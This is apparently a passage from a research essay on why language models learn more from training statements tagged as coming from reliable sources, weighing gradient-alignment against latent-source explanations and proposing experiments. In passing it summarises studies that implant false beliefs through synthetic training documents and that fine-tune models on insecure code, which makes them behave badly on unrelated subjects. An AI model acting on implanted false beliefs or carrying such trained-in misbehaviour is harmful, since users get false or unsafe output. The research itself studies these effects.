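Small batches again produce a regularizing effect, but this doesn't clearly support the gradient-alignment account, because the effect is on the size of gradients and the flatness of the loss, while SGD's connection to alignment came through the variance penalty. The nearest equivalent to that penalty among Adam's five terms is a weighted sum of the slopes of the gradient variances, and its coefficient is so small at the settings studied that Cattaneo and Shigida neglect it. Another term also involves changes in variance, but they argue informally that it has no consistent direction. All of their settings have $\beta_1$ of at least 0.9, so the calculation doesn't rule out a stronger alignment effect in an optimizer without momentum, such as Adafactor in its default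 form.

So far, the work on Adam-type optimizers does not support assuming that SGD's alignment bias applies to the IML experiments. It gives good reason to expect some implicit bias that depends on batch size, but not one that favours aligned gradients between definitions and their questions. An image version of the experiment used AdamW and also showed IML, so the effect does not seem to require plain SGD.

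## How a model could infer which sources are trustworthy

A careful reader of a model's training documents would judge each source by its past statements and believe its new ones accordingly. The latent-source account starts from this idea and, unlike the gradient-alignment account, requires the model to represent something about the source.

### An ideal reasoner

Suppose each source has a fixed but unknown reliability $r$, the probability that any one of its statements is true. Before reading anything, an ideal reasoner treats all values of $r$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this starting point the Beta(1,1) distribution. The reasoner then checks $n$ of the source's statements and finds that $k$ are true. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each value of $r$ is now proportional to

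$$r^{k}(1-r)^{n-k},$$

which is the Beta($k+1$, $n-k+1$) distribution. Its mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\frac{k+1}{n+2},$$

and the reasoner believes the source's next statement with this probability.

| Track record | Distribution of $r$ | Belief in the next statement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 true | Beta(21,1) | 21/22 ≈ 0.95 |
| 15 of 20 true | Beta(16,6) | 16/22 ≈ 0.73 |
| 0 of 20 true | Beta(1,21) | 1/22 ≈ 0.05 |
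| No statements yet | Beta(1,1) | 1/2 |

A specific claim such as "qwe is Curie" can have a probability of 1/2 when its source is unknown, even if qwe could be any of many people. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely candidates, and the source names the right person with probability $r$ and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. The chance that it names Curie correctly is $r/N$, and the chance that it names Curie wrongly is $\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{1-r}{N-1}=(1-r)/N$. Once the source has named Curie, the probability that it is right is therefore $r$, regardless of $N$.

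A source's good record is not enough to make a very implausible claim likely. If a yes-or-no claim starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, support from a source whose 20 earlier statements were all true raises it only to about 2%. Language models show a comparable limit. *Believe It or Not* found that training Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents often gave it robust false beliefs, but that beliefs contradicting basic world knowledge stayed fragile. One model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, then correctly identified the law as false when asked to critique a text that asserted it.

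In the two-stage experiment, the reasoner can check every Stage 1 definition against the QA pairs. After 1,000 definitions that fit and 1,000 that don't, its estimates are 1001/1002 for the reliable tag and 1/1002 for the unreliable one. Stage 2 contains no QA pairs, so the estimates don't change. The reasoner concludes that bgn is Darwin. It gives almost no weight to the claim that qwe is Curie, so it answers questions about qwe as it would have before reading the definition, with a sensible guess such as "King".

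The real models resemble the reasoner only roughly. Their gap between the tags was small on ordinary questions, while the reasoner's would be nearly as large as possible. The models also learned some false definitions in Stage 1, and on entity attribution they did better with the brand-new tag than with the reliable one.

That last result is the hardest to reconcile with the ideal reasoner. A reasoner that starts from Beta($a$, $b$) believes an unknown source with probability $a/(a+b)$ and a source with $k$ true statements out of $k$ with probability $(a+k)/(a+b+k)$. The second probability is always higher, so no Beta prior, however trusting, makes the reasoner believe an unknown source more than one with a perfect record. Either the models aren't tracking reliability in this way, or something else also affects how they learn from a tag they have never seen.

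### Averaging over a hidden variable

The reasoner's rule is one case of a general formula. If an output $y$ depends on a prompt $x$ and on something unobserved, $z$, then

$$p(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x)\,dz .$$

The first factor, the likelihood, is the probability of the output if a given value of $z$ is correct. The second, the posterior, is the probability of that value given the prompt. The prediction is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the posterior.

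Suppose the question is what bgn did, and the hidden variable is whether bgn's definition is true. If it is true, the answer is "Scientist". If it is false, assume the chance of "Scientist" is 5%, the share of scientists among people in general. For a source that was right 20 times out of 20, the probability of "Scientist" is then $\frac{21}{22}+\frac{1}{22}\times 0.05\approx 0.96$. It is about 0.53 for an unknown source and about 0.09 for a source that was wrong all 20 times.

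Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, use the same formula to interpret models trained on text from artificial grammars, where the hidden variable is the grammar that produced a text. They also write a version for models that saw labels on some of their training documents but get none at test time:

$$p(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid x,j)\,p(j\mid x)\,dj ,$$

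where $j$ is the label. The model has to work out which label the text would have had, and then predict as if that label were there.

The question "What did bgn do?" poses a similar problem because it carries no tag. The only clue to the tag is the alias itself, which appeared next to the reliable tag during Stage 2. Whatever the model knows about bgn's source must therefore already be in its parameters, whereas in Higuchi and colleagues' experiments a longer prompt could reveal the grammar.

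The formula holds for any probability distribution with a hidden variable, so a model's predictions can fit the formula without the model carrying out the two steps internally. The formula also describes an ideal learner's beliefs, but gradient descent only lowers the loss on the documents it is given and is not designed to produce such a learner.

### Reliability as an explanation

Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, works backwards from an observation to a hypothesis that would account for it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* interprets IML as abduction, where the hypothesis is that a source is reliable. If the source that says xyz is Cleopatra is reliable, the answers about xyz should describe a queen who lived in Egypt. They do, which supports the hypothesis. The answers about abc do not describe Socrates, which counts against the source that says abc is Socrates.

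This evidence would build up quickly. Suppose a randomly chosen name would fit all five training answers about an alias one time in 50. One definition that fits favours "this source is always right" over "this source names people at random" by 50 to 1, and two such definitions favour it by 2,500 to 1. After 1,000 definitions, a model that reasoned this way would have far more evidence than it needed.

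The paper proposes this reading of IML but does not test it on sources. Its experiments used three invented chatbots, each with an odd habit. The researchers trained GPT-4o on descriptions of the chatbots, without examples of their replies. They then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German, and asked for its name. It answered "Pangolin", the German-speaking chatbot, at least 84% of the time, up from 49% without those earlier replies. GPT-4o failed the test for the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini failed it for all three.

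A second experiment is closer to IML because it measured how earlier training affected later training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o over seven rounds on answers with a growing share of words that begin with vowels, the habit of a chatbot called Axolotl. A model first trained on the descriptions reached a share of about 50% after four rounds, while a model without that training needed all seven.

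Descriptions can therefore make later training more effective, but it is less clear that this happens because the model infers which chatbot it is supposed to be. The model's tendency to call itself Axolotl mostly declined after the second round, before the sharp rise in vowel words at the fourth. From the sixth round, it was below its starting level. The researchers suggest that the model may have been forgetting its earlier training. If so, the inference explanation is still possible, but this result does not support it.

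They also describe a way to get the right answer with less reasoning. Training on the descriptions might give a chatbot's name and its habit similar internal representations, so that seeing the habit activates the name. A source tag could work the same way, activating whatever the model associates with definitions that fit the answers, without the model comparing hypotheses. Either process can fairly be called "inferring trustworthiness" if the resulting behaviour is the same, but such an association should transfer less well to unfamiliar evidence about a source.

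### Recalling where a fact came from

According to the selective-retrieval hypothesis, the difference between the tags matters only when the model answers a question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe how this could happen. During Stage 1, the model stores definitions with either tag, but in slightly different ways because the tags are different strings. It also learns to look up stored definitions when it answers questions. Definitions with the reliable tag improve its answers and those with the unreliable tag make them worse, so it learns to rely on the first kind and avoid the second.

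In Stage 2, the model stores each new definition in much the same place as the old definitions with the same tag. It could store "bgn is Darwin" and "qwe is Curie" equally well. But when the model is asked a question, the lookup habit from Stage 1 leads it to use the fact about bgn and not the one about qwe.

Every part of the lookup habit lowers the ordinary loss in Stage 1, because the QA pairs directly reward good retrieval. The optimizer can therefore produce the habit without accounting for Stage 2, and the habit only has to persist through Stage 2 training. The hypothesis also explains why the two kinds of definition can have the same training loss but lead to different answers.

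In terms of the labelled formula, the model recalls $p(j\mid x)$, or which tag probably came with bgn, and answers accordingly. It only needs to recall some feature of the stored fact that differs between the tags, not the tag's exact string.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest looking for circuits, small groups of connected components inside the network, that block the retrieval of definitions with the unreliable tag. They also suggest altering the model's internal activity so that it treats a definition with one tag as if it had the other. If selective retrieval is right, intervening when the model answers should recover the fact about qwe. One of their results is already some evidence against the simple form of this hypothesis. A probe for the tag failed on definitions in the standard word order even though IML was present.

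### Tags that mean "is" and "is not"

The model may instead learn the tags as if they were words. By the end of Stage 1, the reliable tag would mean something like "is" and the unreliable tag "is not". In Stage 2 the model would then be training on "bgn is Darwin" and "qwe is not Curie", so it would plausibly answer questions about bgn as though bgn were Darwin and questions about qwe as though qwe were someone other than Curie.

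Stage 1 gives the model a reason to learn which tag is reliable. The model learns facts about xyz and abc from the QA pairs, and these can help it predict the name in a definition. After the reliable tag, the name should fit what the model knows about the alias, but after the unreliable tag that knowledge is misleading. A model that has learned this difference can predict the definitions slightly better. The gain cannot have been large, because the training losses for the two kinds of definition were almost the same, and a model that had memorized every definition would not benefit from knowing the difference.

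Language models can represent negation in a way that would produce the right behaviour. *How language models process negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found two mechanisms. The more prominent one builds a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" makes liquids and solids more likely. The other uses attention heads, the components that move information between words, to suppress concepts related to the negated word. If the unreliable tag worked like "not", the phrase "not Curie" would rule out one person among thousands and leave the model's guesses about qwe nearly unchanged.

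A random string, however, has no such meaning until fine-tuning gives it one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can do this, using an in-prompt control that put each definition directly before its question. The model learned to follow definitions marked with one tag and ignore those marked with the other, and it did the same for new aliases.

The latent-source account depends on this generalization. But the control is much easier than the main experiment in one respect, because every training document with a definition shows whether that definition helps with the question after it. In the main experiment, the model has to combine information from separate documents to infer this.

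The control also tests only definitions in the prompt, and a model can treat the same content differently depending on whether it comes from a prompt or from training. In *Believe It or Not*, a persuasive prompt often made Llama 3.3 70B use a false fact in practical tasks and indirect reasoning, but the model often abandoned the fact when a second model argued against it. When the fact was implanted by training on documents, the model usually kept it through the same debate. If a model follows a definition in the prompt, that is therefore weak evidence that it would adopt the definition as a lasting belief.

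Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the idea of learned meanings more directly by fine-tuning a model on definitions that used "is" and "is not", whose meanings it already knew from pretraining. The "is" definitions had the expected advantage on entity attribution but not on questions about people's attributes, whereas random tags produced a gap on both measures.

The entity-attribution result shows that a word's meaning can affect what a model learns from a training statement. But the missing gap on attribute questions suggests that the model learns more in Stage 1 than that one tag means "is" and the other "is not". If IML depended only on knowing those meanings, real words should have produced the whole effect, and probably more strongly. The model may also learn to use a stored definition to answer questions about occupation or nationality, which the QA pairs in Stage 1 would train and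 a list of "is" and "is not" statements would not.

### Why should a meaning change the weights?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the more basic objection that knowing what a tag means explains how a model behaves when the tag is in its prompt, but not why the model would "change how it updates" when it trains on a statement with that tag. A model that understood both tags perfectly could still learn to predict the Stage 2 definitions without changing its answers about bgn or qwe. They therefore call the learned-meaning idea an interpretation of their results rather than a principled explanation, since it would not have been enough to predict those results in advance.

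The objection applies to any version of the latent-source account in which the tag changes what the model learns. It does not apply in the same way to selective retrieval, because the model can store both kinds of definition equally well and the only difference is in what it retrieves.

The best reply is that an update always depends on how the model processes the text. In a definition, the tag comes first, so it can influence the model's internal activity at every later word. Consider one layer of the network, a matrix of weights $W$ that turns an incoming vector $a$ into $Wa$. Let $a_D$ be the vector that reaches this layer when the model is about to predict the name in a definition, and let $\delta_D$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weights is then $\delta_D a_D^{\top}$. After one SGD step, the layer's output on a later question, where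 the incoming vector is $a_Q$, changes by

$$-\eta\,\delta_D\,(a_D\cdot a_Q).$$

The definition affects the answer only to the extent that $a_D$ and $a_Q$ overlap. Suppose the question produces the vector (1, 0), a definition with the reliable tag produces (0.8, 0.6), and one with the unreliable tag produces (0.28, 0.96). All three vectors have length 1, so if the $\delta_D$ vectors are equally large, a step on either definition changes the layer's output on that definition by the same amount, and the model can fit both equally quickly. But the layer's output on the question changes by 0.8 times that amount for the reliable tag and only 0.28 times that amount for the unreliable one.

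A tag could change what the model internalizes without changing the loss. After the reliable tag, the model might process "bgn" much as it does in a question, so training would associate "Darwin" with bgn in general. After the unreliable tag, it might process "qwe" as part of a quotation from a doubtful source. Training would then associate "Curie" mainly with that context, and the model would learn little about qwe beyond what the source claims.

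It also links the gradient alignment and latent source inference accounts. For this layer, the inner product of the definition's gradient and the question's gradient is $(\delta_D\cdot\delta_Q)(a_D\cdot a_Q)$, so a tag that changes how the model represents a definition also changes gradient alignment. A learned representation of the source could be what aligns the gradients, which the theory of SGD's implicit bias explains only weakly.

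But the reply explains only how updates *could* differ, not why Stage 1 would make them differ in the useful direction. The Stage 1 loss rewards good answers, and gradient descent does not take into account how a step will affect later updates. Perhaps the model already processes credible and doubtful statements differently after pretraining, and Stage 1 only has to connect the random tags to that existing distinction. This would make the result in large pretrained models much easier to explain, though it cannot be the whole explanation, because a weaker form of IML appears in networks without pretraining.

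Experiments on a different problem show that the meaning of a training prompt can change what a model generalizes from the same answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily, the model learned to use both. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English when the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals.

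In another test, the researchers trained models on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. A prompt that described the code as subtly faulty greatly reduced this side effect, but a very similar prompt without that description did not, and neither did a meaningless string.

One of their experiments is particularly close to IML because fine-tuning first gave a label its meaning, and that meaning then influenced later training. In the first stage, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to answer in capitals after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". In the second stage, the researchers tried prompts that depended on these associations. Tan and colleagues report that such prompts changed what the model generalized only if it had learned the association first.

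This is good evidence against the general claim that a label's meaning can only matter while the label is in the prompt, but it doesn't show that IML works the same way. Tan and colleagues suggest that their prompts make an unwanted habit less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. In IML, the training losses are essentially the same for both tags, so a difference in surprise probably doesn't explain why the tags have different effects.

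The prompts also may not stop the model from learning the habit. Tan and colleagues protected models against the side effects of insecure code, but the models still behaved badly under some test prompts. One of these was "You write insecure code", which did not appear in training and does not ask for bad behaviour in general. The researchers describe this as mysterious. The training prompt may have affected where the model stored the habit, and so which later prompts could bring it out. If so, the result would support something like selective retrieval as much as a difference in what the model learned.

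## Where the two accounts predict different results

The gradient-alignment and latent-source accounts could both be true, just as Krasheninnikov and colleagues say gradient alignment and selective retrieval could both be true. A learned representation of a source's reliability might be what aligns the gradients. Two results from deliberate meta-learning show how much the accounts overlap and narrow down which experiments could distinguish them.

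### Gradient steps as Bayesian inference

Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, showed that MAML can be read as a form of approximate Bayesian inference. They suppose that each task $j$ has its own parameters $\phi_j$, drawn from a prior distribution that depends on shared parameters $\theta$. If $x_j$ is the data from task $j$, the probability of all the data is

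$$p(X\mid\theta)=\prod_j\int p(x_j\mid\phi_j)\,p(\phi_j\mid\theta)\,d\phi_j .$$

Like the latent-source formula, the integral averages over an unobserved variable, here $\phi_j$. Choosing $\theta$ to make this probability high is called empirical Bayes, because the data determine the prior. The integral is too hard to compute for a neural network, so Grant and colleagues instead evaluate the integrand at a single estimate of $\phi_j$, reached by a few gradient steps from $\theta$. This makes the objective the same as MAML's.

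A few steps can stand in for a prior because they leave the parameters close to where they started. Take a single parameter with the loss $\frac{h}{2}(\phi-\phi^*)^2$, which is lowest at $\phi^*$. After $k$ steps from $\theta$ with learning rate $\eta$, the parameter is at

$$\phi_k=\phi^*+(1-\eta h)^k(\theta-\phi^*).$$

This is also the most probable value of $\phi$ under a Gaussian prior centred on $\theta$ with variance

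$$q=\frac{(1-\eta h)^{-k}-1}{h}.$$

With $h=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, one step covers 10% of the distance to $\phi^*$ and corresponds to a prior variance of 0.11. Ten steps cover 65% of the distance and correspond to a variance of 1.87, which is a much weaker prior.

The match is exact for linear regression with squared error. In a neural network, the prior is only implicit, and a few gradient steps need not reach the most probable value under any prior one could write down in advance. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues, 2019) makes the prior explicit by adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\phi-\theta\rVert^2$ for moving the parameters $\phi$ away from their starting values $\theta$. In the one-parameter example, setting $\lambda=1/q$ gives the same answer as stopping early.

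An experiment can't refute the latent-source account by showing that gradient steps produce the effect, because gradient steps can be a form of inference. But the unobserved quantity in Grant and colleagues' model is the set of parameters that suits a task, and nothing in the model represents whether a source is trustworthy. In Stage 2, training on the definitions tagged bgn and qwe also starts from the same $\theta$. For the tags to matter, $\theta$ must already make the model use its parameters differently on the two kinds of definition. The Bayesian reading is compatible with this difference but doesn't explain how it would arise.

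The result also depends on MAML's objective, which measures the loss *after* the trial steps. Stage 1 never does this.

### Making a gradient step act like a prompt

The ideal reasoner in the latent-source account reads a statement and adjusts its beliefs. A language model does something similar when the statement is in its prompt. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, asked whether one training step on the statement could have the same effect. If $c$ is a passage and $q$ a question about it, they wanted parameters $\theta$ for which

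$$P_{\theta-\eta\nabla\ell(\theta;c)}(\cdot\mid q)\approx P_{\theta}(\cdot\mid c,q).$$

The left side is the model's answer after one step on the passage, without the passage in view. The right side is its answer with the passage in the prompt. They searched directly for parameters that bring the two sides close together, using a MAML-like procedure. It takes the step, compares the resulting answers with those of a fixed copy of the model that has the passage in its prompt, and adjusts the starting parameters to reduce the difference. A second version used the correct answers as targets and gave very similar results.

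The experiments mainly used Llama 3.2 1B. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the model answered 87.7% correctly with the passage in its prompt and 47.3% after an ordinary gradient step on the passage. Meta-training with correct answers raised the second figure to 58.6%, which closed a little over a quarter of the gap. When the model had to continue Wikipedia text, meta-training closed more than half of the corresponding gap. Restricting both the meta-training and the later gradient step to a small set of added parameters raised SQuAD accuracy to 72.0%, still well below the result with prompting.

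This is a problem for any version of the latent-source account that assumes a model learns from a training statement as it would from a prompt, which this model did not do by default. A model that would treat a source as unreliable in a prompt could still update on that source's statements in some other way during training.

The comparison is a little unfair to IML, which needs only a small difference between two tags after ten passes through the definitions, whereas Zhang and colleagues required a single step to provide nearly everything a prompt does. They also found that they could improve later learning about as much with a rank-1 update to each weight matrix (one built from just two vectors) as by changing all the weights freely. This makes IML more plausible, because Stage 1 may not have to reorganize the weights much to alter what the model learns in Stage 2.

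The meta-trained model from Zhang and colleagues would fit both accounts of IML. Its starting point is one from which gradient steps on a passage help it answer questions about that passage, and after the step it behaves more like a reader who has absorbed the passage. This doesn't explain how ordinary training could reach such a starting point, which Zhang and colleagues had to search for.

### What is left to disagree about

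The two accounts predict different results only if each is tied to a specific cause. In the gradient-alignment account, as defined here, the optimizer's implicit bias produces the alignment. In the latent-source account, the model represents how reliable a source is, and this representation produces the difference in what the model learns or recalls. The view that a source representation aligns the gradients without help from the optimizer's bias counts as a version of the latent-source account.

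Measuring gradient alignment doesn't distinguish the two accounts. If a small step on bgn's definition lowers the loss on questions about bgn, the first-order formula implies that the two gradients have a positive inner product, regardless of why the loss falls. Selective retrieval also predicts this, because if the model answers questions by retrieving from where it stores reliable-tag definitions, a step that writes bgn's definition there will lower the loss on those questions. Finding no better alignment would be a problem for both accounts, at least if the measurement accounted for how the optimizer rescales each parameter's step.

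A more consistent track record should also strengthen IML on either account. Suppose a share $t$ of a tag's definitions fit the QA pairs. In the earlier example of the variance penalty, an internal connection from definitions to answers gave a squared gradient distance of 3 for a definition that fits and 7 for one that doesn't, compared with 5 without the connection. The average with the connection is therefore

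$$3t+7(1-t)=7-4t .$$

The connection reduces the penalty by $4t-2$, which rises from 0 at $t=0.5$ to 2 at $t=1$. After many statements, the ideal reasoner's belief in the next one is close to $t$. Both quantities rise linearly as the record improves, so the rise that Krasheninnikov and colleagues observed is not evidence for one account over the other.

Both accounts can also explain why the effect is larger in larger models. A model that knows more about Cleopatra can build a more useful connection from her name to the answers and better judge whether a definition of xyz is true.

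The six tests below are more promising. Krasheninnikov and colleagues connect the gradient-alignment account with batch size. The prediction for batch size when accuracy is matched and all the other predictions are inferences from what each account requires.

### Batch size and learning rate

SGD's variance penalty scales with the learning rate divided by the batch size, so the gradient-alignment account predicts that IML depends on this ratio. In image classification, Smith and colleagues found that test accuracy depended on the ratio. Different batch sizes gave about the same accuracy when the ratio was the same and the batches weren't too large. They found the same pattern when they instead kept the learning rate fixed and scaled an explicit penalty with the batch size.

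An equivalent test of IML could compare three versions of Stage 1:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Strength of the variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | $\eta$ | 1 |
| 1,024 | $\eta$ | About 1/4 |
| 1,024 | $4\eta$ | About 1 |

The gradient-alignment account predicts that the gap between the tags will be smaller in the second row than in the other two, which should have similar gaps. The latent-source account predicts equal gaps in all three rows once the models have learned equally well, because the evidence about each source is the same in every row.

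That condition is hard to meet because the second run makes a quarter as many updates as the first over the same number of epochs. At the same learning rate, it needs about four times as many epochs for its weights to move as far. Both accounts predict less IML in a model that has learned less from Stage 1. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that IML weakened as batch size increased, but accuracy on everything else fell too.

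If experimenters match runs on accuracy for questions about people with reliable-tag definitions, they hold fixed part of what the optimizer's bias is supposed to change. Matching on both training loss and held-out accuracy for people without definitions would be safer. They should also keep Stage 2 identical across runs, since the accounts disagree about what Stage 1 does. The existing batch-size experiments trained on all the data in a single stage, so they could not separate the two accounts.

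The test needs plain SGD, because changing the batch size with Adam can alter the implicit bias in other ways. For example, Cattaneo and Shigida predict that when $\beta_2$ is fixed at 0.999, averaging gradients over more steps (a larger $\beta_1$) helps the model reach flatter regions when batches are large and hinders it when they are small. With Adam, IML could therefore change with batch size for reasons unrelated to alignment between definitions and questions.

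### Adding the penalty by hand

Full-batch training removes the variance penalty. If the penalty causes IML, adding it back explicitly should bring IML back. An experimenter could divide the Stage 1 data into groups of 256 documents, compute a gradient for each group, and add Smith and colleagues' variance term to the loss, while still using all the data at every step. Setting the term's coefficient from the learning rate of a successful small-batch run would make the penalty about the right strength. The penalty has to apply equally to both tags, because rewarding alignment only for definitions with the reliable tag would build the result into the experiment.

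The latent-source account predicts that full-batch training will produce IML without the penalty, provided the model learns Stage 1 well enough. If that happens, IML doesn't require the optimizer's small-batch bias. If IML is absent at full batch but returns with the penalty, that would strongly support the gradient-alignment account, and would be considerably better evidence than a correlation with batch size.

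A third possibility is that IML is absent and the penalty fails to restore it. This result would be hard to interpret because the precedents conflict. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, matched SGD's performance on CIFAR-10 with full-batch training and explicit regularization, so it is possible to replace the implicit effect by hand in image classifiers. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, studied convex problems, where the loss has a simple bowl-like shape. They prove that SGD needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable loss on new data, while full-batch descent can need $1/\varepsilon^4$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, these are 100 and 10,000 steps. Regularizing the training loss essentially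 doesn't help. This is a worst case and language models are not convex, but it shows that small batches can have advantages that an added penalty fails to reproduce.

The penalty can also fall because the gradients shrink, so experimenters would have to track gradient norms as well as angles. The penalty also takes a lot of computation and memory. Smith and colleagues estimate that differentiating their regularizer usually adds an overhead of five to ten times, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could keep only a few gradients in memory for models with more than a billion parameters. The small networks that show IML without pretraining are therefore the obvious place to try the penalty.

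### A source with no record

With one reliable and one unreliable source in Stage 1, the latent-source account predicts that the model will learn more from a new tag than from the unreliable source's tag, but less than from the reliable source's. This is because the Stage 1 sources determine the prior for sources in general, as in empirical Bayes.

The gradient-alignment account doesn't predict how a new tag would compare with the two familiar ones. If Stage 1 mostly builds alignment for the reliable tag, a new tag should behave like the unreliable one. If the pretrained model already has some alignment for any sentence that links two names, and Stage 1 mostly removes it for the unreliable tag, a new tag should do about as well as the reliable one. It would do even better if Stage 1 had made the model less responsive to both familiar tags.

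The new tag's lead over the reliable tag in two-stage training is hard to reconcile with an ideal reasoner. But it is only weak evidence for the gradient-alignment account, because the opposite result would also have been consistent with that account.

The test could be refined by training on ten tags and varying how many are reliable. An ideal reasoner would trust a new source about 90% of the time if nine of the ten were reliable, and about 10% of the time if only one was. But the gradient-alignment account could predict a similar shift. If training on nine of the ten tags strengthens a connection from definitions to answers, the simplest solution is for the model to use that connection for every definition except those with the unreliable tag, including those with a new tag. The order of the tags is therefore still the more informative measurement.

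### New topics, formats and names

If the model learned in Stage 1 that a source is reliable, it should also learn more from that source's statements of kinds that were not in Stage 1. If Stage 1 only aligned the gradients of certain strings with those of certain questions, the benefit should fade as the text becomes less similar to the Stage 1 data.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' two datasets would make a convenient test. Stage 1 could establish the tags with definitions of famous people, and Stage 2 could use the same tags to define films and books. Stage 1 would also need some QA pairs about films under aliases, without definitions, to teach the model the question format. To test a change of format, Stage 2 could replace "[tag] bgn Darwin" with a sentence such as "[tag] According to many texts, bgn refers to Darwin". IML also occurs when the definitions use the longer wording, but that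 does not show whether trust learned from one wording carries over to the other.

Incomplete transfer would not refute the latent-source account, since a sensible reader might trust a source about queens but not about cinema. Renaming is a cleaner test because it leaves the source's reliability unchanged. After Stage 1, the model would train on documents stating that each source now uses a different random string, and Stage 2 would use only the new strings. The latent-source account predicts that the model would still learn more from the reliable source under its new string than from the unreliable source under its own. The gradient-alignment account predicts little or no such advantage, because the alignment is tied to the old string and whatever resembles it. The renaming documents should state the link in both directions, since models that learn "A is B" often fail to recall that B is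 A.

Zhang and colleagues' results show that the benefit of an improved starting point can be narrow. Meta-training on Wikipedia text barely changed what the model learned from a step on a SQuAD passage. Accuracy was 47.3% without meta-training, 47.8% or 48.0% with meta-training on Wikipedia text, depending on how they combined the training, and 58.6% with meta-training on SQuAD itself. The gradient-alignment account would predict this kind of failure, although their training rewarded learning from any passage and had nothing to do with trust.

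The entity-attribution results show one modest transfer to a new form of question. But those questions are so similar to the definitions that the gradients could easily align even if the model had no general notion of a reliable source.

### Telling the model about a source

So far the model has learned about each source from its track record. Another test would be to train it first on documents stating that a source invents its claims, and then on that source's definitions. If the model infers how reliable a source is, the warning should make it rely on those definitions less.

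The gradient-alignment account, by contrast, predicts that the warning would barely change how much the model learns from the source's later definitions. The warning isn't a definition, and no QA pair shows whether the source's definitions help, so the bias of SGD would have no effect. If the warning did reduce this learning, it would probably have done so by changing what the tag means to the model.

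A null result would be informative only if the model had learned the warning, which takes more than one document. In *Believe It or Not*, implanted facts typically began to take hold in Llama 3.3 70B after 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each. Varying the documents made little difference on direct questions about a fact, but it helped the model use the fact in less direct ways. Changing how much the model learns from a source is a very indirect use of a warning, so the warnings would have to be numerous and varied.

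The experimenters should also check that the model calls the source unreliable when asked, and that it discounts the source's claims when they appear in a prompt. If it does both but still internalizes the source's new definitions as fully as those from other sources, that would be strong evidence against the latent-source account. A stronger version of the test would give the warning about a source with a good record. The latent-source account predicts a compromise between the record and the warning, and the size of each effect would show how the model weighs them.

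### Steering what the model learns

Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activity while it processes text. To find a vector for trust, one could average the activity over statements from credible sources and subtract the average over statements from doubtful ones. In the proposed test, researchers would add this vector while the model trains on "[unreliable tag] qwe Curie" in Stage 2, then remove it before asking the model about qwe. If the model's representation of trust controls what it learns, the model should be more likely to answer "Scientist" than it would be without steering.

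The test could not distinguish the two accounts if the steering vector came from the two tags. In the earlier one-layer example, adding the difference between the two tags' vectors to the unreliable definition's vector turns it into the reliable definition's vector, and the effect of a training step on the question rises from 0.28 to 0.8 times the effect on the definition. Both accounts predict this increase, because the steering replaces one definition's activity with the other's.

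The trust vector should therefore come from unrelated material, such as credible and doubtful news reports, and the experimenters should compare it with random vectors of the same length. The latent-source account predicts that the trust vector will work better than the random vectors if the model connects the random tags with a general idea of credibility. The gradient-alignment account gives no reason to expect this, although any vector can change learning if it happens to increase the overlap between definitions and questions.

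Steering the model only while it answers would test selective retrieval. If steering works only during Stage 2, the difference comes from what the model learns.

A model that fails the test may still have learned the definition, but in a way that depends on the vector, so that it loses access to the definition when the vector is gone. Tan and colleagues' training prompts had a similar effect on unwanted habits, which often did not appear once the prompt was removed. Asking about qwe both with and without the vector would help distinguish this from a failure to learn.

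| Test | Gradient-alignment expectation | Latent-source expectation | Tested in the original IML experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change batch size and learning rate in Stage 1, with accuracy matched | IML follows their ratio and disappears at full batch | No change | Partly: batch size varied, accuracy unmatched |
| Add an explicit alignment penalty to full-batch training | The penalty restores IML | IML is present without it | Untested |
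| Introduce a source with no record | No fixed order | Between the reliable and unreliable sources | Tested, with different orders in different set-ups |
| Change the topic, the format or the source's name | IML fades with dissimilarity and does not follow a new name | Trust carries over, most clearly to a new name | Untested, apart from new question wordings |
| State in training documents that a source is unreliable | Little change | The model learns less from that source | Untested |
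| Steer a general trust direction during Stage 2 | No special effect compared with other directions | The model learns more from the steered definitions | Untested |

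## Gradient measurements and batch-size experiments

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the gradient-alignment account by measuring whether the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag align better with the gradients of their questions. They also varied the batch size to see whether IML weakened along with SGD's implicit penalty. Both results mostly fit the account, but neither is good evidence about what causes the alignment.

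### How they measured alignment

The measurement uses people from Stage 2, such as bgn and qwe, at a time when the model has trained only on Stage 1 data. The model has therefore never seen their aliases, their definitions or any questions about them. For each person, Krasheninnikov and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on the definition and on each QA pair, then compared the two with a metric $\rho$. They averaged over the $k$ questions about each person and over the $n$ people with the same tag:

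$$\mathbb{E}[\rho]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\rho\big(\nabla(\text{Def}_i),\nabla(\text{QA}_{i,j})\big).$$

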